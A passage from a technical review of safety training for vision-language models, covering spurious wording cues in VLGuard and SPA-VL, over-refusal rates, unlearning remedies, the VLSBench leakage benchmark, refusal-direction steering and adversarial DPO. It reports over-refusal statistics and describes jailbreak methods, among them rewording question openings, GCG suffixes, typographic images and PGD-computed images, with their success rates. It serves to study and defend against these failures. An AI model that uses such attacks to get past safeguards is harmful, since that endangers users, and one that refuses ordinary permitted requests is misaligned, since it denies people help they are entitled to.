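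The change in refusals is harder to dismiss than the rate of harmful answers, because it doesn't depend on the relevance judge. One rewording cut the mixed-SFT model's refusal rate on these questions from 99.8% to 70.1%, so whether the model refused depended heavily on how a question began.

The weakness also appeared on other tests. With three rewordings, the mixed-SFT model's ASR rose from 0.6% to 48.8% on MM-SafetyBench and from 0% to 20% on FigStep, though the FigStep figure seems to represent only 10 of 50 questions. Adding noise to the VLGuard images, blurring them or altering their colours changed the ASR on reworded questions by less than one percentage point, so the model was reacting to the text.

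### Over-refusal from the same cause

Wording can also make a safety-trained model refuse safe questions. When Chen and colleagues reworded VLGuard's safe questions to begin in a way associated with refusal, the mixed-SFT model's refusal rate rose from 4.5% to 91.8%. The model without safety training refused 0.36% with either wording.

Even without rewording, the two VLGuard-trained models refused 69% and 60% of SPA-VL's safe questions, compared with 15% for the model without safety training. On VLGuard's own safe questions, their refusal rate was below 5%. A test set written by the same process as the training data can hide both over-refusal and vulnerability.

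*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* had already found that the training mixture matters. It used XSTest, which includes 250 safe text questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91.2% of them before safety training and only 41.6% after training on VLGuard alone. Adding 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples raised this to 80.8%, and 5,000 text-only examples from another dataset worked equally well. Safety fell slightly, with the share of XSTest's unsafe questions that the model answered rising from zero to 6%. These results fit the idea that a model needs training on ordinary answers to many kinds of wording before it stops refusing questions because of their wording.

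Other models also become too cautious after training on VLGuard. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that InternVL2-8B became noticeably less helpful, while LLaVA-1.5-7B did not. The paper attributes the difference to the ordinary examples in the training mixture, which came from LLaVA's training data and so suited only LLaVA.

The effect on a newer model was larger. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Rong and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking the harmless requests in MOSSBench, a test of over-refusal. The model refused 21% of them before safety training and 95% after training on VLGuard. After training on another dataset, Think-in-Safety, it refused 64%. Neither study isolates question wording as the cause, but they show that over-refusal is not unique to LLaVA.

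### Does preference training have the same problem?

Preference training can turn a question's opening into a signal to refuse, even though both answers in a preference pair respond to the same question, so the opening can't by itself identify the better one. If refusals are the chosen answers to most questions with a particular opening, DPO can reduce its loss by making refusals more likely whenever that opening appears. PPO can also make refusals more likely after that opening if the reward model scores them higher on those questions.

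Chen and colleagues tested this on the LLaVA-1.5-7B model trained with PPO on about 30,000 SPA-VL pairs. The attack success rate on SPA-VL's unsafe questions rose from about 12% to nearly 30% after one rewording, and passed 60% with more rewordings. Refusals of safe questions rose from about 39% to nearly 79% after one rewording, then levelled off around 90%. For the DPO model, they show example conversations in which rewording had similar effects, but don't report rates.

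The SPA-VL paper reported no unsafe answers from this PPO model on its own harm test, which appears to use the same questions. The relevance judge may explain why Chen and colleagues' starting figures differ. SPA-VL often teaches a model to give a helpful warning, and Chen and colleagues would count a detailed, relevant warning as a successful attack if their refusal check missed it. The 39% refusal rate on safe questions is clearer evidence of a problem, since the model without safety training refused only 15%.

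The PPO results show sensitivity to wording, but they are weaker evidence than the VLGuard results that a spurious correlation with refusal is the cause. For VLGuard, Chen and colleagues attacked with an opening strongly associated with answering. For SPA-VL, they chose an opening that is rare in the training data and suggest that it disrupts the phrasing patterns the model has learned. Almost any training might work less well on unfamiliar phrasing, so this attack could succeed without a spurious correlation.

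Safety Mirage is also inconsistent about the most common question opening in SPA-VL. It describes the opening as still associated with unsafe answers in the main text, but uses it to trigger refusals of safe questions in the appendix. One could plausibly explain either association after seeing the result.

The comparison between the VLGuard and SPA-VL models can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. A cleaner test would train one copy of LLaVA with SFT and another with DPO on the same questions, then reword the test questions in the same way. Chen and colleagues collected harmful LLaVA answers to VLGuard questions for one of their unlearning experiments, and those could have served as the rejected answers in preference pairs.

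Wu and colleagues got large gains on JailBreakV's disguised text by training on SPA-VL's preferences. This is some evidence that preference training teaches more than wording, because a model that had learned only which openings to refuse would be unlikely to improve that much on such different prompts.

Preference data can contain shortcuts in the answers as well as the questions. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a set of safety preferences for such patterns and found that the odds of an answer being chosen were 25.5 times as high if it contained apologetic language. Of the answers with such language, 89% were chosen. A model trained on these pairs could learn to apologise without learning much about harm. The data were text-only, so the size of the effect may differ for VLMs.

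### Unlearning as a remedy

Chen and colleagues propose replacing refusal training with machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge or behaviour from a trained model while preserving the rest. They adapted two unlearning methods used for language models, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU).

NPO is DPO without the chosen answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, start from the DPO loss and drop its first log-ratio. In the notation used earlier for DPO, where $\Delta(y_l)$ is the change in the rejected answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, this gives

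$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)\right]$$

DPO can reduce its loss by making the chosen answer more likely or the rejected one less likely, while NPO can only make the rejected answer less likely. The factor $2/\beta$ changes the scale of the loss but not what minimises it.

An older unlearning method, gradient ascent, also makes unwanted text less likely, but it gives each example the same weight even after the text has become very improbable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that this soon makes a model produce gibberish. NPO weights each example by $2\sigma(\beta\Delta(y_l))$, which equals 1 at the start, as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 0.6$, the value Chen and colleagues used, the weight falls to about 0.09 once the log-probability has dropped by 5, so the example then has little effect on training.

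This loss does not specify what the model should write instead. Chen and colleagues also departed from the usual form of NPO by training on the harmful questions alone, without harmful answers. Their version therefore lowers the probability the model assigns to the questions, and any change in its answers is indirect.

RMU changes the model's internal vectors. Chen and colleagues used LLaVA's own harmful answers here, with Llama-2-13B-Chat selecting the most harmful one for each question, so this is a bootstrapped signal. For each harmful question and answer $x$, the method minimises

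$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,v\rVert_2^2\big]$$

The term $M_\theta(x)$ is the set of vectors at selected layers (layers 4 to 6 in these experiments), $v$ is a random vector, and $c$ sets its size. Training pushes the representation of harmful material towards noise, so the later layers have little information for producing an answer.

Both methods need a second loss that preserves ordinary behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that the standard preservation terms could leave a VLM unstable or make it collapse, so they added ordinary fine-tuning on LLaVA's data and VLGuard's safe examples.

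### How well unlearning works

After three rewordings, the ASR was 12.9% with NPO and 10.2% with RMU, compared with 55.0% for mixed SFT. The abstract reports a 60.27% cut in ASR and an 84.20% cut in unnecessary refusals, which are percentage-point gaps between SFT and RMU models after rewording. On the original questions, SFT remained slightly safer. It was also safer on SPA-VL's unsafe questions as originally worded, where mixed SFT had an ASR of 14.3%, NPO 18.5% and RMU 17.7%. After rewording, mixed SFT had the highest ASR at 37.7%, compared with 24.2% for NPO and 22.6% for RMU.

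Unlearning reduced general ability only a little. Accuracy on VQAv2, a broad set of questions about images, fell from 78.5% to 77.3% with NPO and 77.0% with RMU. On ScienceQA it fell from 69.5% to 68.0% and 67.7%. Mixed SFT scored 78.2% and 68.3%, about a point higher than the unlearning methods on VQAv2 and less than a point higher on ScienceQA.

The over-refusal result is less well supported. On the original unsafe questions, 94% of the RMU model's responses were irrelevant and only 5% were refusals. For NPO, 46% were irrelevant and 51% were refusals. The judge is instructed to label vague, badly written or nonsensical answers as irrelevant, and Chen and colleagues count irrelevant answers as safe. But their over-refusal measure counts only refusals. If RMU also gave useless answers to safe questions that resemble harmful ones, its over-refusal score would still be low. The accuracy tests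 make widespread damage unlikely, but they contain mostly everyday questions that don't resemble harmful ones.

Unlearning doesn't remove the bias in the data either. Chen and colleagues call their approach label-free because it uses no refusals as targets, but it still divides VLGuard into questions to forget and questions to retain, and the questions in the two groups begin with different words. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU in text models as highly sensitive to keywords. Once the model detects a hazardous concept, RMU distorts the model's representations of every later token in the prompt. A method with that tendency could replace one dependence on words with another, although the results after rewording suggest that Chen and colleagues' approach depends much less on how a question opens.

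The tests against optimised attacks are limited. Chen and colleagues also tried GCG. They computed one 20-token suffix on the original LLaVA and added it to the test questions. The ASR was 72.9% for the original model, 5.5% for mixed SFT, 3.9% for NPO and 2.3% for RMU. They conclude that the spurious correlations are a bigger weakness than computed tokens. But they didn't recompute the suffix for the trained models, so they only tested a transfer attack.

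In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) used several unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU, to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to forget the identities of celebrities. They found that many of the methods hid the knowledge instead of removing it, and that related context or further training could bring it back. Forgetting a celebrity's identity is a different task from withholding harmful help, but claims that unlearning erases harmful knowledge should also be tested by trying to recover that knowledge.

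### Later work and a remedy in the data

Later papers have mostly cited the finding without repeating the test. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), for example, uses it to argue for a different training method. Chen and colleagues tested only LLaVA-1.5 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear how strongly a newer model's refusals would depend on a question's opening words.

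Other work suggests that better data could make SFT less of a problem. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding et al. (2026) trained models on questions that require reasoning about safety across several images. They report large reductions in ASR on several safety benchmarks and a 0.83% gain in average accuracy on five general benchmarks.

Wu and colleagues address the shortcut more directly. Their ContraSafe-VL dataset contains 10,115 pairs in which the question is identical but one image makes it safe and the other unsafe, so no word in the question can predict which version is safe. They train on these pairs with ordinary DPO plus a loss of the same form as mDPO's image term.

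Removing the clue from the text could move it into the image. In an example from *SAVeS* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B correctly helped with a task in a safe scene but refused when the researchers added meaningless circles or a danger sticker. Wu and colleagues therefore edited some safe scenes to make them unsafe and some unsafe scenes to make them safe, so that traces of editing would not always indicate the same label.

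When both runs started from the same SFT model, training on ContraSafe-VL gave higher average safety scores than training on SPA-VL for all three VLMs tested, by 1.1 to 3.1 points. On Qwen3-VL-8B, however, SPA-VL scored higher against JailBreakV's disguised text (84.3 vs. 79.6). The comparison doesn't show how much ContraSafe-VL's contrasting pairs contributed, because they make up only 38% of the dataset and the two runs used different losses.

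## VLSBench: whether the tests require understanding the image

Unlike the contrasting pairs that Wu and colleagues trained on, many safety benchmarks also state in the text the danger shown in the image. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this visual safety information leakage and built VLSBench to avoid it.

### What leakage looks like

Suppose a photograph shows a charcoal grill burning inside a closed tent, and the user asks, "How do I keep a charcoal grill burning all night inside a closed tent?" A safe answer warns about carbon monoxide. A model could give that warning without seeing the photograph, because the question mentions both the grill and the tent. If the user instead asks, "How do I keep this going all night?", the text is harmless and only the photograph reveals the danger.

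Hu and colleagues define leakage using a judge $J$, which labels a text $T$, or a text with an image $I$, as safe or unsafe. An unsafe pair leaks if the text alone gets the same label:

$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

VLSBench applied this test to four benchmarks, with GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 Vision (a safety classifier that accepts images) as judges. The table shows the share of unsafe pairs that leak, calculated from the paper's results.

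| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3 Vision | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 99.3% | 93.4% |
| JailBreakV, undisguised requests | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| HarmBench, requests with images | 97.1% | 92.3% |
| VLSafe | 99.7% | 100% |

The Llama Guard figures are weak evidence. When the same team later tested this classifier, it recognised only 5% of unsafe answers to questions whose danger was in the image. A classifier that barely uses images will give the same verdict with and without them. GPT-4o did much better on that test, and it still found leakage in more than 90% of unsafe pairs.

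SafeBench is the question set used in FigStep, an attack that normally keeps the text harmless. But in the SafeBench examples that Hu and colleagues show, the text repeats the harmful activity, so their figure probably doesn't apply to FigStep in its usual form. VLSafe leaks by design, since its images are harmless and all the harmful content is in the questions.

### How VLSBench was built and scored

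For some VLSBench questions, ChatGPT listed dangerous objects and scenes, and GPT-4o wrote an image description and a harmful question for each. For the others, Qwen2-VL-72B wrote harmful questions about images from existing datasets. GPT-4o then rewrote the questions to remove the harmful details and discarded any that were still openly harmful or had lost their original meaning.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated pictures from the descriptions. Qwen2-VL-72B checked each one and revised the prompt if something was missing, for up to three rounds. GPT-4o removed image-text pairs that didn't match or were safe, and people reviewed the rest. This left 2,241 pairs with 1,957 different images, 63% of them generated. The pairs cover violence, illegal activity, self-harm, erotic content, hate and privacy. Some images show an obvious danger, such as a gun, while others only suggest one.

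GPT-4o also judges the answers. It receives the image, the question and the answer, and labels the answer as a refusal, a safe answer with a warning, or unsafe. The safety rate is the share of answers with either of the first two labels, so higher is better, unlike with an attack success rate (ASR).

Hu and colleagues checked this judge on 200 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. It correctly classified 91% of the safe answers and 84% of the unsafe ones, whereas the text-only Llama Guard 3 missed every unsafe answer. The sample was probably harder to judge than usual, since a judge that passed 16% of all unsafe answers could not produce a safety rate below 16%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 6.6%. Even so, a difference of two or three points between models on VLSBench means little.

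### Text-only training against multimodal training

The main experiment compares versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with and without images. Hu and colleagues used VLGuard for multimodal supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and SPA-VL for multimodal DPO and PPO. Their text-only SFT used 2,000 harmful questions with safe answers and 1,000 harmless questions with ordinary answers. Their text-only DPO used the SPA-VL preference pairs with the images removed. All figures below are safety rates.

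| Training | JailBreakV | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| SFT, text only | 95.8% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| SFT, multimodal | 81.9% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% |
| DPO, text only | 90.1% | 90.6% | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| DPO, multimodal | 97.1% | 96.6% | 99.9% | 27.0% |
| PPO, multimodal | 88.0% | 96.4% | 99.7% | 35.5% |

On the three leaky benchmarks, text-only SFT does about as well as the multimodal methods, and it even beats multimodal SFT on JailBreakV's disguised text. On VLSBench, every multimodal method does better than every text-only one. LLaVA-1.5-13B shows the same gap, scoring 28.0% after multimodal SFT and 14.7% after text-only SFT.

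The DPO rows are the most informative because both runs used the same preference data. Text-only DPO achieved 85% to 97% of multimodal DPO's improvement on the leaky benchmarks but only 36% on VLSBench. The text-only and multimodal SFT runs differed in their questions and answers as well as their input types, so images may not explain the whole gap between them. There was no text-only PPO run, so PPO's lead can't be attributed to images.

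The DPO comparison also qualifies the earlier finding that DPO can ignore images. Removing the SPA-VL images from training halved LLaVA-1.5's VLSBench score, so the model did learn something from them, but not much. SPA-VL's PPO model gave almost no unsafe answers in its developers' own tests, yet GPT-4o judged 64.5% of its VLSBench answers unsafe.

A low ASR on a leaky benchmark may therefore show only that the model has become better at refusing harmful text, not that it can judge what a picture means. That improvement is still useful, since even a blank picture can make LLaVA-1.5 comply with harmful text it would otherwise refuse.

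MM-SafetyBench leaks less, and multimodal training also did better there. On its typographic images, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a safety rate of 95.2% after multimodal SFT and 62.4% after text-only SFT. Many of the benchmark's questions share a phrase about what "the image shows", which never appears in the text-only training data, and Hu and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for the gap. If they are right, some of the advantage comes from familiar wording rather than image understanding, as in Safety Mirage.

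Multimodal DPO averaged only 68.6% on MM-SafetyBench in these tests, although the SPA-VL paper reported an attack success rate below 1%. The evaluations used different judges, which may have scored the benchmark's many advice questions differently.

### Does a high VLSBench score require image understanding?

Text-only training worked much better on a newer model. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 13.8% on VLSBench without safety training, 67.4% after text-only SFT and 78.4% after multimodal SFT. Text-only SFT therefore produced about 83% of the improvement that multimodal SFT did, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that text-only training is notably insufficient.

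Ding et al. applied a similar text-only recipe to the same model and tested it on MSSBench, the situational benchmark that pairs each request with a safe scene and an unsafe one. The model's accuracy on the unsafe scenes fell from 5.0% to 3.8%. One possible reason for the difference from VLSBench is that many VLSBench images show something plainly dangerous. A model could learn from text to be careful around guns and drugs, then apply that caution when it recognises them in a picture. MSSBench's images are harmless on their own, so the model has to work out why the request is unsafe in that scene.

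A test that replaced images with captions suggests that failing to see the danger is only part of the problem. Hu and colleagues gave 200 of the questions to two language models without vision, with and without short descriptions of the images. The descriptions raised Llama-3.1-8B's safety rate from 20.5% to 33.5% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 13.5% to 22.0%. Most answers were still unsafe. Short captions may omit important details, but the models also seem to have trouble connecting a harmless question to a dangerous situation.

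A prompt helped LLaVA-1.5-7B more than any of the training methods. Its safety rate on 500 questions rose to 44.5% when the researchers instructed it to examine the image, consider whether the request was safe in that context and refuse with a warning if it wasn't. This suggests the model has some relevant ability that it doesn't use by default. But the prompt could also have made the model more cautious about everything, which VLSBench can't detect because it contains no safe pairs.

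Some of the labels are debatable too. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify the VLSBench pairs instead of answering the questions. GPT-4o labelled 68.5% of them unsafe, but only 21.4% of its answers in the original study were safe, so it can apparently recognise a danger when asked about safety and still give an unsafe answer. GPT-5 labelled only 42.4% of the pairs unsafe. It may have missed more dangers, or it may have regarded many of the questions as borderline, which this comparison counted as safe.

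VLSU is a stricter test of whether models combine images and text. Its 8,187 pairs use real photographs, and people rated the image, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Models were about 90% accurate when the image and text were each unsafe. When both were safe alone but unsafe together, accuracy fell to 20–55%. In 34% of the errors on combined inputs, the model had classified the image and the text correctly on their own.

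Recent open models such as Qwen3-VL-8B, which started at 95.3% in the tests by Wu and colleagues, have little room to improve their VLSBench scores. Removing harmful words from the text also doesn't remove every shortcut. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), an audit of five safety test suites, notes that a safety label can be predicted from the identity of an image or its pixel statistics.

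### Safety learned from text can carry over to images

VLSBench set out to explain a result from Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024). In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, they trained only the language model inside LLaVA, using only text. Their unlearning loss makes harmful answers less likely and a stock refusal more likely, while keeping answers to ordinary prompts close to the original model's. They argue that this should protect against image attacks because all inputs eventually pass through the language model.

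They tested the result on JailBreakV and on Jailbreak in Pieces, an attack that hides part of a harmful request in the image.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | ASR, Jailbreak in Pieces | ASR, JailBreakV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% |
| Text-only unlearning | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Multimodal unlearning on FigStep | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| Multimodal SFT on FigStep | 61.1% | 38.2% |
| Multimodal SFT on JailBreakV | 7.9% | 6.8% |

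Text-only unlearning took 2.2 hours, compared with about 14 for the multimodal runs. But the FigStep data were few and repetitive, and multimodal SFT on the more varied JailBreakV data did almost as well against Jailbreak in Pieces. The comparison is therefore better evidence about variety in the training data than about the value of images, and Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harms covered matters more.

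Leakage can't explain all of these results. At least some of the Jailbreak in Pieces prompts refer only to "the objects in the image", and in one example the unlearned model correctly identified drug equipment before declining to help. So a model that learned to refuse from text can also refuse because of something that appears only in a picture.

It is less certain whether this leaves a usable model. Chakraborty and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary image questions was almost unchanged, at 68.5%. When Hu and colleagues repeated the method, the model scored zero on two tests of general ability because it produced repetitive text. This may be because they trained all the weights, whereas the original study trained a small set of added ones. Repetitive text is rarely harmful, so the model's 99.8% safety rate on SafeBench shows very little. A gentler text-only method based on negative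 preference optimisation preserved most of the model's abilities, but the model scored only 11.7% on VLSBench.

Transfer from text also varies between models. In Ding et al.'s tests, text-only SFT cut FigStep's ASR from 50.0% to 3.6% on LLaVA-1.5-13B but only from 38.8% to 30.6% on InternVL2.5-8B. SFT on VLGuard brought both to zero. *Text2VLM* (2025) likewise reports that LLaVA and another open VLM family, VILA, refused harmful prompts less often in multimodal form than as text, especially when the prompts were medical.

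Refusal directions provide stronger evidence for transfer. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) recorded a model's internal vectors for harmful text prompts that it refused and harmless ones that it answered. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average and scaled the result to length one, which gave a direction $\hat d$ that points towards refusal. They then moved the model's internal vectors along $\hat d$ when the input included an image.

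At first this also caused refusals of safe images. Image inputs as a group already lay towards refusal in this space, whatever they showed. The researchers corrected for this by averaging the vectors for randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content, and subtracting that average, $\mu_{\mathrm{neu}}$. Apart from a tiny constant for numerical stability, their method, MARS, changes an internal vector $h$ as follows:

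$$h' = \begin{cases} h + r\,\hat d & \text{if } (h - \mu_{\mathrm{neu}})\cdot \hat d > 0 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model moves towards refusal only if the corrected vector already points that way. The distance to the nearer of the two text averages is $r$, which keeps the change within the usual range. The method needs no retraining or harmful images.

For the main test, the researchers asked models to describe safe and unsafe images. Before the change, no model refused to describe more than 0.5% of the safe images.

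| Model | Unsafe images refused, before | Unsafe images refused, after | Safe images refused, after | MMMU accuracy, before | MMMU accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% | 51.3% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% | 50.8% | 38.2% |

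The correction is essential because without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images. With it, a direction found entirely in text distinguishes safe from unsafe pictures fairly well, even though the request to describe them doesn't indicate which are unsafe. This supports the view that VLMs often detect visible harm but fail to refuse. The large drop on MMMU, a test of academic questions with images, shows that the method can still damage a model.

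These images are unsafe by themselves, however, so the test doesn't require the model to combine a harmless image with a harmless question. D'Incà and colleagues didn't test MARS on VLSBench. On videos paired with harmless prompts, MARS raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL3.5's only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

### Training with reasoning about several images

Ding et al. argue that models need to learn how to reason about safety in a scene, not just when to refuse. Their dataset, MIS, pairs each question with two images. In one test example, pictures of a camera and a bedroom are harmless separately but together suggest secret filming. The training answers, written by the larger InternVL2.5-78B, describe the images, explain what is unsafe about the request and then give a safe response. Their method, MIRage, uses SFT on 4,000 of these examples and 500 ordinary ones, without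 preference pairs.

On the MIS test questions, MIRage cut InternVL2.5-8B's ASR from 80.1% to 0.2% when the images showed obvious dangers, and from 84.5% to 0.2% when they didn't. Surprisingly, the training questions leak, because Ding et al. put the questions with openly dangerous text in the training set and kept the neutral ones for testing. A model can evidently learn from leaky questions to handle ones that don't leak, at least when the training answers explain the danger.

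All the MIS test questions are unsafe, though, so MSSBench, which includes safe scenes, better shows what the model learned. The table shows InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy, with the average calculated from the two columns.

| Training | Safe scenes | Unsafe scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 3.0% | 51.3% |
| Text-only SFT | 99.3% | 1.0% | 50.2% |
| SFT on VLGuard | 63.3% | 60.3% | 61.8% |
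| SFT on VLGuard, answers rewritten with reasoning | 88.3% | 35.4% | 61.9% |
| MIRage | 87.7% | 40.0% | 63.8% |

SFT on VLGuard produced the highest accuracy on unsafe scenes, but mostly by refusing more often. When Ding et al. replaced the safe scenes with a plain white image, the model still refused 48.7% of the harmless requests. Adding reasoning to the VLGuard answers greatly reduced unnecessary refusals but also made the model miss more unsafe scenes, so average accuracy hardly changed. MIRage improved the average by another two points, but it still got 60% of the unsafe scenes wrong, and its accuracy on safe scenes was 12 points lower than before training.

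## ADPO: preference training against altered images

VLSBench, MIS and MSSBench use the same pictures for every model. A white-box attacker can instead compute a new picture for one particular model, and ordinary preference data contain no such pictures. In *Adversary-Aware DPO* (ADPO), Weng, Lou and colleagues search for a change to the training image that would make the model give harmful help, then train the model to refuse despite the change. Against one white-box attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack success rate (ASR) was 33.0% after ordinary DPO and 0.5% after ADPO.

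### Adversarial training

ADPO builds on adversarial training, which researchers developed to protect image classifiers from small changes to pixels. Write $v$ for the image, $q$ for the question, $y$ for the answer the model should give, and $\eta$ for a change added to the pixels. Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, v+\eta,\, q,\, y)\Big]$$

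In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change, no larger than $\epsilon$, that makes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ as high as possible. In the outer part, the developer adjusts the weights to keep the loss low despite that change. This is called a min-max problem, and with $\epsilon = 0$ it reduces to ordinary training.

No known method solves the inner part exactly for a network as large as a VLM, so Weng and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the pixels in small steps that make the model perform worse, and brings the image back within the limit if a step exceeds it. The model therefore learns to resist the changes PGD finds, but a better search might find others.

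The method is also slow because the developer has to attack the model throughout training. On LLaVA-1.5, one training iteration took 45 seconds with DPO and 227 seconds with ADPO.

### How ADPO changes DPO

For each harmful request, ADPO looks for the change that makes the rejected answer $y_l$ most likely:

$$\eta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert \le \epsilon}\; \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid v+\eta,\, q)$$

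It uses these changes in two stages. It begins by training a new reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{AT}}$, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ref}} = -\log \pi(y_w \mid v+\eta^*,\, q)\; -\; \alpha \log \pi(y_u \mid v_u,\, q_u)$$

The left-hand term makes the refusal $y_w$ more likely when the image contains the harmful change. The other term, weighted by $\alpha$, preserves ordinary behaviour using harmless images $v_u$, questions $q_u$ and answers $y_u$. Apart from the search for $\eta^*$, this is supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

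ADPO then trains the final model on preference pairs, again with altered images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v+\eta^*, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{AT}}(y_w \mid v, q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid v+\eta^*, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{AT}}(y_l \mid v, q)}\right]\right)$$

The ADPO loss looks like the ordinary DPO loss, but the model being trained receives the altered image while the reference model receives the original. Suppose the two models are still identical, and altering the image lowers the refusal's log-probability by 5 and raises the harmful answer's by 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin is $0.1 \times (-5-10) = -1.5$. The loss is about 1.70, compared with 0.693 at the start of ordinary DPO, and the pair's weight in training is 0.82 instead of 0.5. An image that breaks the model's refusal therefore has a large effect on the next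 update.

The loss for a pair falls below 0.693 only when the trained model gives the refusal a higher probability, relative to the harmful answer, on the altered image than the reference model does on the original. If the reference model strongly favours the harmful answer, the loss can fall while that answer remains far more likely than the refusal. Using a reference model that already refuses avoids this problem on the training pairs.

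Weng and colleagues also tested each change separately. AR-DPO uses the new reference model but runs ordinary DPO on unaltered images. AT-DPO keeps the ordinary reference model and uses the altered images in the DPO loss.

### Results on LLaVA-1.5

The training set has only 200 harmful image-text pairs. Eighty come from HarmBench's multimodal requests, 40 combine HarmBench text requests with blank images, and Weng and colleagues made the other 80 by turning HarmBench requests into typographic and generated pictures. In most runs, every chosen answer is the same one-sentence refusal. The researchers also used 500 examples from LLaVA's instruction data to preserve general ability, and trained small sets of added weights (LoRA).

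They tested the models on 200 of HarmBench's standard requests with two white-box attacks. VisualAdv computes one image alteration meant to work for every request, while MMPGDBlank computes a separate image for each request. Another test, which needs no gradients, pairs text jailbreaks with related images. HarmBench's classifier judged the answers. The table also gives scores on MM-Vet and on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 everyday questions about images that GPT-4 grades.

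| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | ASR, universal image | ASR, image per request | ASR, text jailbreaks | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 84.0% | 42.0% | 29.9 | 59.5 |
| SFT | 19.0% | 76.0% | 27.1% | 28.6 | 53.6 |
| DPO | 12.0% | 33.0% | 9.6% | 28.9 | 54.4 |
| Direct adversarial training | 20.0% | 17.5% | 28.4% | 28.9 | 58.6 |
| AR-DPO | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 23.3 | 47.7 |
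| AT-DPO | 7.5% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 28.9 | 51.6 |
| ADPO | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 24.2 | 48.2 |
| ADPO with explained refusals | 2.5% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 29.2 | 57.7 |

SFT and DPO perform almost equally well against fixed image attacks. On typographic images, SFT cut the attack success rate from 22.2% to 0.5%, and DPO cut it to 0.7%. On a mixture of FigStep and MM-SafetyBench questions, SFT cut it from 55.1% to 10.3%, and DPO cut it to 8.8%. But when the attack computed an image for each request, it succeeded 76.0% of the time after SFT and 33.0% after DPO. Someone who tested only on fixed images would have missed both the remaining weakness and the difference between the two methods.

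But the 43-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of preference pairs. DPO made ten passes over its data, while SFT made only two. On LLaVA-1.5, SFT also weighted the loss on ordinary examples 30 times as heavily as the loss on refusals, so its training on refusals was comparatively weak. More passes or a lower weight on ordinary examples might have improved SFT's result.

The DPO figure also doesn't measure what a large preference dataset can do. Weng and colleagues used 200 pairs, although they repeated them and chose attack formats close to those in their tests. SPA-VL has 93,258 pairs, and training on 1,000 of them barely improved LLaVA-1.5's results on public benchmarks. A model trained on all of SPA-VL might resist computed images better than theirs, or it might learn more about harmful wording without becoming harder to attack through pixels.

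A method that requires no training also beat ordinary DPO on the per-request attack. It turns images that seem unsafe into text descriptions before the model answers, and it cut the ASR from 84.0% to 25.0% with almost no change in the LLaVA-Bench score. The drop makes sense because a description carries a picture's content but not its exact pixel values. The method did much worse than DPO against text jailbreaks, with an ASR of 37.3%.

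### Which part does the work

On LLaVA-1.5, almost all of the improvement comes with the new reference model. On the per-request test, 2 of 200 attacks succeeded against AR-DPO and 1 against ADPO. AT-DPO, which uses the ordinary reference model, did clearly worse, with 17 successful attacks. On the universal attack, there were 5 successes against AR-DPO and 10 against ADPO. The differences between AR-DPO and ADPO on both tests could be due to chance.

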